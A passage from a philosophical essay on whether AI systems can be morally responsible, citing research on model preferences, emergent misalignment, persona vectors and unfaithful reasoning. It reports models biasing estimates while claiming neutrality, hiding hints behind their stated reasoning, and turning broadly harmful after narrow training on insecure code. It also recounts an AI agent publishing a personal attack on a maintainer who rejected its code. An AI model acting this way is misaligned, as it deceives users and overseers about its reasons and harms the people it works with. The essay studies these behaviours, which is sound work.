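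When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time. When they compared the steps with the unrelated statements, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences rose without a dip. A single reversal fails a sequence on this test, and a looser test found a rising trend in 77.2% of cases. The models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, on which the people who wrote the training text disagree. Size alone did not make models more consistent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found, but OpenAI's models were more consistent when they could reason before answering.

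*Incoherent Values?* also contains a comparison that favours the character reading. After only the first phase of training, the model GLM-4.5 passed the strict test 10.1% of the time. The version with later training passed 79.5% of the time with reasoning off. This is roughly what we would expect if later training settles the model into a single character, as Marks and colleagues propose. But Ajayi and colleagues scored the first version from its probabilities rather than its answers, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

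Inconsistent choices may reflect several rankings rather than noise around a single one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that models still made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. Several rankings predicted the choices better than one. A model that slips between characters could produce this pattern, but so could a person torn between her family and her work. If each ranking went with a recognisable voice or topic, that would support the idea that the model slips between characters.

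### What models say they value

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models. If a man tells a pollster that he would pay more for free-range eggs and then buys the cheapest ones, his answer is a stated preference and his purchase is a revealed one.

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), researchers first asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. They then gave each model dilemmas in which each possible action served different values, and counted which values its choices favoured. If the models' choices had matched their answers, the correlation between the two rankings would have been close to 1, but it was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked directly and first when choosing.

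Both models' choices were more consistent than their statements. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, Claude's choices scored 0.762 across five contexts, while its statements scored 0.550 across five ways of asking. GPT-4o's scores were closer, at 0.692 for choices and 0.629 for statements. So we would do better to judge these models by what they choose than by what they say about themselves. But the choices were still only answers to written dilemmas, and both models have since had several successors.

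A model's stated values may differ from its choices because it is playing two parts, a thoughtful interviewee when asked about values and the hero of a story when given a dilemma. One could test this by asking the model, in the middle of the dilemma, what matters most to it. If its answer then matched its choice, the earlier mismatch would have come from changing parts. If the mismatch remained, the model would be playing a single character whose words and choices disagree, as people's often do. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes a related test, in which models were told the values behind each action to see whether their choices changed. Later training generally made the choices more consistent, though not for every model.

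### Whether the preferences affect anything else

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences act as incentives, since a preference that appears only in questionnaires would hardly be a will. They first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences about government policies and about whose lives to save, for example people of one nationality or another. Then they asked each model to write an essay, a grant proposal abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models compared the resulting texts without knowing about the promised funding.

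Work done for the favoured prize won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work written after an appeal to try hard beat work written without one 76.8% of the time. Work written by a model told it was a "world-class" writer also beat work written by a model told it was a "skilled" one in 61.2% of comparisons. We would expect this on the role-play view, since a model playing a better writer should write better.

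Zhou and Ackerman's result with the prizes is harder to interpret. A translator who privately cares more about one country than another might be ashamed to translate worse for the one she likes less. The result therefore fits both a model without real preferences and a model that has them but is too scrupulous to let them affect its work. They also found that models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, beating work with no prize attached only 40.5% of the time. This could reflect a trained reluctance to help with harmful requests rather than concern for those who would suffer. If models wrote better for their own favourite causes, even while playing a character with no interest in them, this would be good evidence that the preference belonged to the model.

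Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that models' preferences affected their answers in ways users had not asked for. In the prompts, a user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that a bet with a friend depended on the answer. In one version, a number above a threshold would send money to a good cause and a number below it would send money to a bad one. In the other version, the causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's median answer without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet should land on the good side about half the time.

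The researchers measured bias as 2(*p* − 0.5), where *p* is the proportion of answers on the good side, so a model that always answered on that side would score 1. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16. In one run, where an estimate under 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it would ignore the bet, but its estimate fell from 54 million to 48 million, 41 million and then 36 million. Some Qwen models, made by Alibaba, openly wrote that they should aim for the good side.

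If a person did this, we would say that she wanted the money to go to the good cause and was fooling herself or us. But we can also read it as a convincing portrayal of such a person, since human writing is full of people who bend a figure for charity while insisting that they are being honest. The bias also didn't depend on a good cause, since it was at or near its strongest when the only stake was whether the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked. Adding the standing instructions used on Claude's website often reduced the bias a lot, though a person might also behave better after being reminded of the rules.

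They also asked models which leisure activities they preferred, and in separate conversations asked them to pick one of two activities at random for a user who couldn't decide. Several models picked their favourites more often, even when they had a clock they could use to make a random choice. This result is harder to explain as a portrayal, because a character who has agreed to choose at random has no reason to express its tastes. Marks and colleagues similarly found that Claude's preferences influenced how a user's coin landed in text outside the Assistant's voice. A stronger test would give the model a character with the opposite tastes and see whether the supposedly random choices followed the character's tastes or the model's.

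In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, but the tasks were different. A preference may more easily influence how persistently an agent tries than how well it writes.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

Training a model to do one bad thing may change much more of its behavior, an effect that Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. One answer suggested a hitman to a user who said she had had enough of her husband, and answers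 to other questions said that AI should enslave humans. On a set of eight questions, the retrained model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate for a retrained GPT-4.1, a later model, was about 50%.

Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. In the same research, Marks and colleagues report that the effect largely disappears when users ask for insecure code. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers is what spreads. If so, training is sensitive to a distinction much like McKenna's. Someone who slips flawed code to a trusting customer shows a disregard for others that someone who writes the same code for a security class does not.

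When narrow training changes a model's answers to such different questions, the resulting tendency is a better candidate for a will than a habit of writing bad code. The effect also appeared in a model that had not been through the feedback phase of training, so it can't just be the results of that phase wearing off. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' internal activity before and after such narrow training. The changes on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions overlapped moderately to strongly, which suggests a common cause.

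The results vary between models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports less aligned answers after training on insecure code in all four model families it covers, including newer Qwen models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a repetition of the GPT-4o experiment in which the largest increase, 23.1 percentage points, was on a test of deception. It also cites an earlier study that found no effect of insecure code on Qwen3-32B.

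Betley and colleagues describe evidence for the character reading. Other researchers found that training on insecure code strengthens a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona", which then becomes active on questions unrelated to code. On this reading, the training made the model more likely to play a nasty character. The character isn't entirely malicious, since these models usually still refuse openly harmful requests.

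The nastiness also depends on the setting, and became more common when researchers asked for answers in a format used for code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. They seemed well behaved in the standard tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have found nothing wrong. But they became misaligned when the instructions mentioned coding, and more so when a larger share of their training data was insecure code.

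A character that appears only in certain settings is what we would expect of a portrayal, but real traits can be limited in the same way. We readily call people aggressive drivers even if they are patient everywhere else. We could learn more by asking the retrained model to play a kind teacher who helps beginners with code. If the teacher kept recommending dangerous things in a friendly voice, the harm would not depend on the nasty character. If the teacher gave good advice, the harm probably did depend on it.

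In most of the tests, another model graded short written answers for harm, and Betley and colleagues say the results may not predict how much harm a system would do in practice. They also describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. That makes the desire account of will harder to apply, since it depends on there being something the agent wants, but it may matter less to someone who looks for a lack of regard.

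### Adjusting a trait from inside

The experiments with prizes and bets change the prompt, and the ones with insecure code change the training. Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it writes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains one such method, called persona vectors. The researchers start with a plain description of a trait, such as being cruel. They record the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for answers that show the trait and for answers that don't. The persona vector **v** is the average activity for the first group minus the average for the second. While the model writes a new answer, they add *α***v** to its activity **h**. A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative *α* suppresses it.

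Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting persona vectors changes how much emergent misalignment a model shows. This is the most direct evidence available that something behind the outputs helps cause them. The method identifies an internal difference that a model's cruel answers depend on, whereas a questionnaire can show only that the model gives them.

Cruelty in a model's output may not be the model's attitude, even when something inside the model causes it. If a pill made a novelist's villains nastier, whatever the pill acted on would be a cause of the cruelty on the page, though the novelist might be as gentle as ever. The same doubt applies to patterns inside the model that go with emotions. If strengthening a pattern for anger produces angry replies, we know that the pattern controls angry writing, but the anger might belong to a character in the text and not to the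 system.

One could test this by strengthening the cruelty pattern in an agent with no character to portray, such as the one that frees space on the photographer's computer. If the agent became more careless with other people's only copies of files, the pattern would be influencing how it treats people and not just the tone of its sentences. One could also measure how active the pattern is when the model summarises a murder trial. If it were just as active there, it would seem to represent cruelty as a topic.

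Finding a trait is also different from producing it. An insult that appears only because a researcher has raised *α* is weak evidence of the system's regard for anyone, and the researcher is in much the same position as the scientists with the radio in Pereboom's first case. If researchers found, before intervening, that the pattern was already strong whenever a poor customer wrote in, this would be evidence about the system itself.

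### Two hostile replies in a hundred, or sixty

In this invented example, two shops each have an assistant called Robin. A tester sends each Robin the widow's letter 100 times, in separate conversations, with the same weights and instructions every time. The first shop's Robin gives 2 hostile replies, and the second shop's gives 60.

With only 100 runs, the first shop's true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, and the second shop's from about 50% to 70%. So the difference between the shops isn't luck, but the tester doesn't yet know what in the letters prompts the hostility. She sends each Robin 100 letters that are the same except that nobody has died and the coat is just the wrong size. Suppose 2 of these get hostile replies at each shop.

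In *Value Leakage*, Betley and colleagues use a formula for cases like this. If *p* is the proportion of hostile replies to the widow and *q* the proportion to the other customer, her letter made the difference in a proportion (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of runs. At the first shop, this is zero. At the second, it is (0.60 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), or about 0.59, so nearly all of the 60 hostile replies are due to something about her being a widow. If the second Robin had also been hostile to the other customer 60 times, the result would have been zero, but only because that Robin was unpleasant to everybody.

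Betley and colleagues point out that one can't tell from a single run whether it was biased. Still, a hostile reply from the second Robin very probably belongs to the pattern, and we can reasonably take it to show a settled readiness to treat widows badly. The 40 decent replies don't cancel this, just as we wouldn't think much better of a landlord for being civil to his tenants two days out of five.

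The tester can then replace Robin with a cheerful assistant called Kim without changing the weights. If Kim is also hostile to the widow about 60 times, the hostility doesn't depend on the character. If Kim is hostile only twice, the hostility came with Robin, and the tester would next check the shop's instructions.

The first Robin is more like a person acting out of character. When a patient clerk snaps at a customer, we look for something that was different that day, such as a sleepless night, but for Robin nothing was different except the random draw. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a rule that allows for this. The model should choose an option more often the better it is for the model, but it also has a small chance of a lapse, in which it chooses without regard to value. If the two hostile replies were lapses, they would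 be little evidence of Robin's regard for widows, much like a slip of the tongue.

Pure noise is unlikely to produce a fluent insult. Training must have left that reply possible, just as a clerk's outburst may show that the unkind thought had been there for a while. But the clerk can be ashamed of it the next morning. The closest Robin has to a better self is the 98 decent replies, which come from other conversations where the insult never happened.

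Rarity can also mislead because the trigger for a behaviour may be rare. A man who would betray his friends only for a million pounds may never do it, because nobody has offered him the money. The tester sent the same letter every time, but real customers all write different ones. If 2 of 100 real customers get hostile replies, and both have foreign names, Robin may be hostile to customers with foreign names almost every time. The shop can find out by sending each of those two letters another hundred times, and then again with the names changed.

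## Whether the system can understand blame and answer it

When the widow complains about the email, Robin, the shop's refund assistant, tells her she is right, calls the remark about her story cruel, and apologizes. From a human clerk, this reply would normally show that he understood the complaint, knew it was about him, and had some idea why he had written the email. Robin could write the same reply without understanding any of these things.

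### Why someone who can't blame can't be blamed

Strawson said little about why he exempted small children. McKenna explains the exemption by what Russell calls the condition of moral sense, which requires a responsible agent to be able to hold people responsible, including herself. Moral sense means being susceptible to resentment, guilt and the other reactive attitudes. McKenna defends the condition partly by comparing responsible agents with speakers and partly by an argument from Darwall's second-personal reasons.

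Such a reason depends on one person's authority to make a demand and another's accountability for meeting it, as when a woman tells you to get off her foot. From here, McKenna's route to exemption is roughly this:

1. A responsible agent must be able to recognise and act on the moral reasons that apply to her.
2. Many of these reasons are second-personal.
3. To grasp a second-personal reason, she must understand what it is to hold someone to a demand, which takes moral sense.
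4. So an agent without moral sense misses a large part of what morality asks of her, and is not fully responsible.

The third step is the easiest to doubt. A servant might grow up believing that nobody owes him anything. He never resents his employers, but he knows they can make demands of him and feels guilty when he lets them down. He seems to understand being subject to demands without thinking that he could make any. McKenna could reply that the servant's guilt is a way of holding himself responsible, and that he would probably be indignant if a guest stole from the house. This reply seems right, and it also applies to AI systems that developers have trained to be helpful and undemanding. Such a system might never complain about its own treatment and still have something like moral sense, if it objected to what people did to others.

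The argument doesn't exempt an agent from every kind of moral assessment. Someone who couldn't grasp the woman's demand might still notice that he was hurting her foot and care about that, though he wouldn't see that he had wronged her.

We can therefore ask whether Robin treats the widow's complaint as a claim on it or only as information about her mood. A shop could program an assistant to offer a refund whenever a message sounded angry enough. That assistant would respond to complaints without taking any of them as a demand, and a customer who calmly pointed out that it had insulted her would get no refund. If Robin gave a calm customer the same answer as a furious one with the same complaint, and turned down an equally furious customer who had no grounds for complaint, it would at least be distinguishing what people are entitled to from how upset they are.

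Oshana (2004) similarly holds, in *Moral Accountability*, that an accountable person must be a moral interlocutor, someone who is alert to the moral reasons for and against her behaviour and can discuss them with others. In human beings the two abilities usually come together. A language model might discuss well why one shouldn't insult the bereaved, yet fail to be alert to those reasons when answering a bereaved customer's refund request.

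### Small children and psychopaths

The two-year-old with the brick can hit you on purpose, but he has no moral concepts. According to Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), having such concepts plausibly requires at least being able to tell moral norms from conventional ones. An older child knows that she could wear pyjamas to school if the teacher allowed it, but that the teacher's permission wouldn't make it all right to hit somebody.

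Unlike the toddler, a language model could probably explain this distinction, and better than most adults could. But the toddler knows what it is like to be hurt and wants his mother's approval, while the model may lack both that knowledge and that desire. His parents also scold him partly so that he will grow into someone they can properly blame. A customer who scolds Robin isn't raising Robin in this way, because complaints usually don't change the model's weights.

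Psychopaths look like a closer match. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, describes them as people of ordinary or high intelligence who can report what others think is wrong and talk about moral arguments, but feel no remorse and have no moral convictions. She cites the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that psychopaths are not full moral agents because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and aren't responsible for being the way they are. She also quotes McKenna, who exempts sociopaths as "incapable of moral understanding altogether".

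McKenna's remark exempts a person who cannot understand morality, but it leaves open whether psychopaths fit that description. Semler points out that they might be bad moral agents, who apply moral concepts correctly but either choose to ignore them or lack the motivation to act on them. If psychopaths are exempt, the reason might also have little to do with morality in particular, since they tend to be poor at governing themselves in general, including at sticking to plans that would benefit them.

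The philosopher Elisa Aaltola thinks psychopaths lack affective empathy, the capacity to feel something of what another person feels. They often have plenty of cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone else feels. She describes autistic people as having the opposite pattern, and since they can be moral agents, she concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy. Semler replies that psychopaths differ from other people in too many ways for the comparison to support her conclusion. Nobody has met a person with excellent cognitive empathy, good self-control and no affective empathy, so we don't know how such a person would treat us.

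Some language models, like psychopaths, contain a great deal of information about what people consider wrong, and there is no good evidence that they feel anything about it. But when we say that a psychopath's knowledge doesn't move him, we mean both that he feels nothing and that he will hurt people whenever it suits him. A model might feel nothing and still be steadily influenced by its information about what hurts people. McKenna's condition concerns whether an agent can appreciate how others will take its acts and adjust them accordingly. A steady influence on conduct is some evidence that a system meets this condition, and the absence of feeling is not obviously evidence against it.

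The effect would have to be more than superficial, though. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) repeats Raphaël Millière's criticism that current training methods produce only "shallow alignment". On this view, training teaches a model to refuse certain requests and repeat certain phrases, but not to reason about conflicts between norms in new situations. An attacker can then exploit those conflicts, for example by presenting a harmful request as a matter of honesty.

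Semler takes from the philosopher Alison Hills a list of abilities that could be used to check how deep a model's understanding goes. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, infer the verdict from the reasons, and give the reasons for the verdict. She can also do this for a similar case. This last ability is the most useful for testing a language model, because the training text probably contains something close to the original case. Suppose Robin explains that calling the widow's story tiresome was cruel because she was grieving. One could then describe a customer who laughs about having invented a dead husband to get a refund, and ask whether calling that story tiresome would be cruel. If Robin had only learned to follow any mention of a dead husband with an apology, it would probably call that cruel too.

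### Whether understanding blame takes feeling

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which donate to charity, betray their friends and otherwise act as we do, without ever feeling pain, sympathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms are something like moral zombies, and that neither could be moral agents.

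Her reason is that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain is like. If a system feels nothing, its "values" can be no more than items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. Nothing on the list matters to the system, so it can't act for moral reasons. Some experience of pain is enough, though, so someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

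In one of Véliz's examples, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. Darwall's distinction weakens the example, because the woman's entitlement to decide who stands on her foot is also a reason to move, independent of her pain. We often respect demands without being able to share the feelings behind them. A man who has never minded a nickname can stop using a colleague's because she asked him to, without imagining how it feels to her. So the reasons McKenna emphasises may depend less on feeling than those Véliz discusses.

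Some of what Véliz says about algorithms also fits the systems of 2021 better than those now in use. She writes that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, but can only program it. If the widow explains to Robin that her son placed the order in her husband's name, Robin may well reverse the refusal without being reprogrammed. Véliz could answer that the explanation is merely more input and that Robin doesn't feel moved by it, but her argument would then depend on her claim about feeling.

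Semler argues that a moral agent could lack phenomenal consciousness, which is the quality of there being something it is like to be in a state. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of the system is available to others, such as memory and reasoning. Semler then considers four abilities that moral agents need: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding them. On the first, someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without there being anything it is like to believe this. On the second, a person can have the concept of sandpaper without ever having touched any.

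Pain is a harder case, since part of the concept seems to come from having felt it. Semler answers that we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use when somebody else is hurt. A machine with only this concept could know that people try to avoid pain, that causing it is bad, and how pain affects what people do. We think it wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. A woman who has been sad can't claim on that basis to understand depression, so if she does understand it, her own feelings can't be what gives her that understanding.

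The example of depression shows that a little experience is not enough for understanding, but some experience could still be necessary. Someone who had never felt low would presumably find depression even harder to understand. Semler admits that the people in these examples all have some feelings, that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that the argument is speculative to that extent. The argument does shift the burden of proof to those who think feeling is necessary. They should be able to say what the machine would get wrong without it, or why the machine wouldn't be responsible even if it got everything right.

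McKenna could give an answer that Véliz doesn't use. Semler concedes that the argument may not affect theories of responsibility that give emotions a central role, such as Strawson's, and McKenna's theory descends from Strawson's. On McKenna's account, as Russell reports it, a reactive attitude involves a belief that someone has fallen short, an emotion, and a motivation to act. If moral sense means being able to feel resentment, a system without feelings fails the condition, however well it reasons.

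McKenna's view that we identify resentment by the behaviour that typically goes with it makes this less certain. An AI agent that handles orders for a charity might conclude that a supplier has been cheating the charity. It might object, ask the supplier to explain, check later invoices more closely, and go back to normal after learning that an employee had made an honest mistake. The agent would then have done most of what resentment usually makes people do. McKenna could still deny that this is resentment, because we might recognise an emotion by behaviour even if the emotion involves more than behaviour. But he would then need to say what the feeling contributes to the agent's grasp of the demand, and he doesn't explain this in his argument about second-personal reasons.

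### Knowing that you were the one

To accept blame, you have to realise that it is for something you did. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, think this is the only one of the usual conditions of responsibility that gives a principled reason for doubt about machines. They hold that a responsible agent must be aware of what it is doing, whether it is right or wrong, its likely consequences, and the alternatives. They see no barrier in principle to a machine representing the last three. A trading program, for instance, may already predict the results of its decisions better than any person.

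They illustrate the remaining condition with Marta, who takes a substance that changes the colour of your nose if you have COVID-19. Bad light hides the change from her, and she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta doesn't realise that she is the Marta in question, she learns that Marta is doing something wrong but not that she herself is doing it. She lacks what philosophers call a *de se*, or first-person, representation, the sort people express with "I".

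Knowing facts about itself by name is not enough for a system to know that those facts are about itself. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller imagine the robots C3PO and R2D2 in a room, each knowing every fact about the room that one could write in a book. Both know that R2D2 is beeping and that C3PO is talking, but it doesn't follow that C3PO knows which of the two it is.

Suppose the widow's shop runs four copies of its refund agent, and one of them reads in a shared log that Assistant 3 closed her account. That copy's instructions begin, "You are Assistant 3." The agent could easily write "I closed her account", but the sentence might only join one label to another. We would learn more from what the agent did next. If it reported Assistant 3 to the manager, it would be treating the entry as news about a colleague. If it stopped closing accounts on the same grounds, tried to reopen the widow's and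 wrote to her itself, it would be using the entry much as Marta would use the discovery that she was the one with the virus.

Whether this is enough depends on what first-person representation requires. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller report that some philosophers explain it by conscious experience. If they are right, we are a long way from knowing whether a machine could have it. Sebastián has proposed instead that it comes from how living things maintain themselves. An AI agent does little to maintain itself at present, because the shop supplies its electricity. Other philosophers deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation, and if they are right, the main source of doubt that Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller identify would disappear.

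They also consider an objection based on McKenna's theory, that machines can't express moral meaning because they don't understand what makes wrong acts wrong. They reply that McKenna's account rests on an analogy with language, and that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could already hold an intelligible conversation on almost any topic, so it might be able to hold a moral conversation too. The analogy doesn't support this inference. McKenna compares acts to remarks, but he doesn't claim that anyone who can make remarks can also do whatever acting responsibly takes. A psychopath, for example, can converse on almost any topic but may not understand what makes wrong acts wrong.

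### A smaller kind of answerability

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that we can hold machines responsible in a limited way without first making them moral agents. He responds to the worry that as AI systems take over decisions in medicine and war, nobody will be responsible when things go wrong. He looks at the different things people do when they hold each other responsible and asks which of them we could do with a machine, rather than broadening the idea of agency to include machines. He acknowledges that this falls short of the robust responsibility we ascribe to people.

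His approach draws on Shoemaker, who separates answerability from both attributability and accountability. A person is answerable if they are open to a demand for their reasons, including their reasons for doing one thing instead of another. Tigard has since suggested designing personal assistants and robots to recognise when people are demanding an answer, and to give one. The photographer could ask her AI agent why it deleted the wedding pictures instead of the old downloads. If it told her that it had ranked folders by size and that nothing in the folder's name suggested it was important, she could change the rule, rename her folders, or complain to the developer.

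This exchange doesn't require the agent to have a moral sense, so it avoids most disputes about consciousness. Tigard also thinks that correcting a system can do some of what sanctions do among people, although he notes that sanctions are less likely to work on a system that surpasses us in general intelligence. People who think blame concerns what someone deserves for past conduct will find this account inadequate. Tigard expects that objection and replies that he is describing ways of holding many kinds of things responsible, not the full relationship between adults.

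Tigard and McKenna disagree about what such practices could establish. Tigard starts from our attitudes and practices and looks for responsibility mainly in the communities that have them, even if those communities now include machines. For McKenna, whether practices of blame are justified depends on facts about the agent. In the same way, a hospital can treat an impostor as a nurse for years, and patients will still be right to ask whether he was one. Tigard's smaller claim still holds, because it makes sense to ask a machine for its reasons even if it can't understand being blamed. But this makes sense only if the machine gives its real reasons.

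### Whether the explanation is the real one

In the third stage of McKenna's exchange, Leslie gives an account of her joke. Her excuse that she didn't know the word was a slur helps her only if it is true. An account has to address why she did what she did. Researchers call a model's explanation faithful when it reports what led to the output. They can test this by changing a suspected cause and seeing whether the output changes.

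In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that included it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. Someone reading the reasoning that left it out would have seen several paragraphs of argument for an answer that the model had switched to because of the hint.

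Both models are now old, and answering a quiz is very different from answering a complaint. But *Value Leakage* reported a similar result in 2026, when a newer Claude model wrote that it would ignore a bet while its estimate shifted towards the side that helped a good cause. In both cases, the explanation would have made a good excuse.

Another experiment suggests where such explanations come from. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is how people explain addition in the text it learned from. If Robin tells the widow that it was "having a bad day", the phrase probably also comes from how people explain themselves in such text.

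Some self-reports depend on what is happening inside the model. In Lindsey's experiment with inserted concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the insertion about 20% of the time at the best settings, and almost never reported one that wasn't there. In a test closer to making an excuse, he put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's earlier answer and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually said it was an accident. When he also inserted the representation of bread into the model's activity just before the word, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

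"I didn't mean to" is the first plea on Strawson's list, and here it partly tracked a fact about what had happened before the word appeared, which an apology learned by rote would not do. But the result also shows how to produce a false confession, and self-reports that fail four times in five are unreliable. Human beings misreport their reasons too, and we still hold them responsible, so McKenna can't demand perfect accuracy. He does need an agent that can sometimes report its reasons correctly and can correct itself when someone points out a mistake.

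The shop could check Robin's explanation without looking inside the model. Suppose 60 of 100 test copies of the widow's letter get hostile replies, and Robin attributes them to the recent order in her husband's name. The tester deletes the order from the records and sends the letter another 100 times. If 58 replies are still hostile, the order had little effect. If only 3 are, Robin's excuse was good.

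Robin's position is worse if the shop asks for an explanation in a new conversation. The assistant then reads the old email in a log and works out what could have led to it, as a stranger might. Its answer may be sensible, even correct, but it is a guess, because the internal activity that produced the email is gone. A clerk who reads his own old letter sometimes has to guess too, which is one reason we trust people's accounts of last week more than their accounts of twenty years ago.

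### What would give an apology weight

An apology requires a commitment as well as a true explanation. Fleig-Goldstein argues that an AI system can be accountable if it has strong enough commitments to the relevant norms, and that obeying a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being committed to it. For example, someone can fail to do enough about climate change and still be committed to doing more. He quotes the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that a committed person must be ready to criticise herself or accept criticism when she falls short, and to try to do better.

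Fleig-Goldstein doubts that anybody will soon be able to identify such commitments from a model's internal states, so he looks for a sign of them in behaviour. He proposes what he calls a meta-reflective capacity, the ability to change one's method when one's resources change, so as to keep pursuing an aim as well as those resources allow. Suppose the photographer's agent normally opens every file before deleting it, to check that a copy exists elsewhere, but one day has too little working memory to do this. If it only had the habit, it might skip the check, whereas an agent committed to protecting her pictures might compare file names instead, or stop and ask her.

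Adaptability is a good test of whether an aim goes deeper than a habit, but Fleig-Goldstein treats it as both necessary and sufficient for a commitment, and its sufficiency is doubtful. He points out that a potential addict isn't committed to using a drug, because being disposed to want it is different from thinking that one ought to have it. Yet many addicts are resourceful and find new ways to get the drug when their money runs out. An agent could be just as resourceful about protecting pictures without regarding the loss of one as a failure it had to answer for. Adaptability seems to leave out the element Bilgrami describes, a readiness to accept criticism.

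One can test for this readiness too, but an apology alone is weak evidence of it. A language model can write an excellent apology because people have written so many, and a company that wants satisfied customers has an incentive to train its assistant to produce them. A false accusation would be a better test. The photographer might write that the agent had deleted her tax records, when she had deleted them herself. If it apologised just as warmly as it had for the wedding pictures, she would learn little from either apology. If it checked the log, told her politely that it hadn't touched the records, and held to this when she got angry, its admission about the pictures would be better evidence of that readiness.

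The photographer could then look at what the agent did after apologizing. It might leave itself a note to ask before deleting pictures, and people rely on reminders too. But if it asked about the wedding folder and then deleted the only recordings of her late father without asking, it would have kept to the letter of its apology without understanding what had angered her.

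## One incident judged step by step

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, maintained by volunteers. In February 2026 one of them, Scott Shambaugh, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent published an article attacking him by name and later apologised. Shambaugh, the agent and the person who ran it each published an account of what happened, so we can apply the four questions drawn from McKenna's conditions to the incident.

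### The submission, the attack and the truce

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. Its operator has stayed anonymous, but *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), a series of four blog posts, quotes the operator's explanation at length. The operator told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog often about its work, and manage its own reminders. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were only a few words long, such as "respond how you want".

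The agent submitted its code on 10 February, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*, a timeline published before the operator came forward. The agent claimed that swapping one function for another would cut a step from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds (36%). The maintainers had labelled the task a "good first issue", a small job they leave for newcomers to learn on. Shambaugh closed the submission, explaining in a short note that the agent was an AI and the task was for human contributors.

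About half an hour later, according to DeepakNess's *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, the agent posted a link to its article in the same thread. Willison (2026) reproduces the comment, which ended: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and argued that he was a hypocrite. It attributed his decision to "insecurity, plain and simple", and Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact. A second article, *Two Hours of War* (MJ Rathbun, 2026), listed next steps, including watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and collecting future incidents to support a case for the rights of AI contributors.

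After the maintainers explained their policy, the agent wrote in the thread that its response had been "inappropriate and personal" and published a third article announcing a truce. SAS's *A New Frontier for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the agent later wrote another post about how bad it felt to face discrimination in open-source projects. The operator came forward about six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's account became inactive.

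### Two ways to divide the exchange

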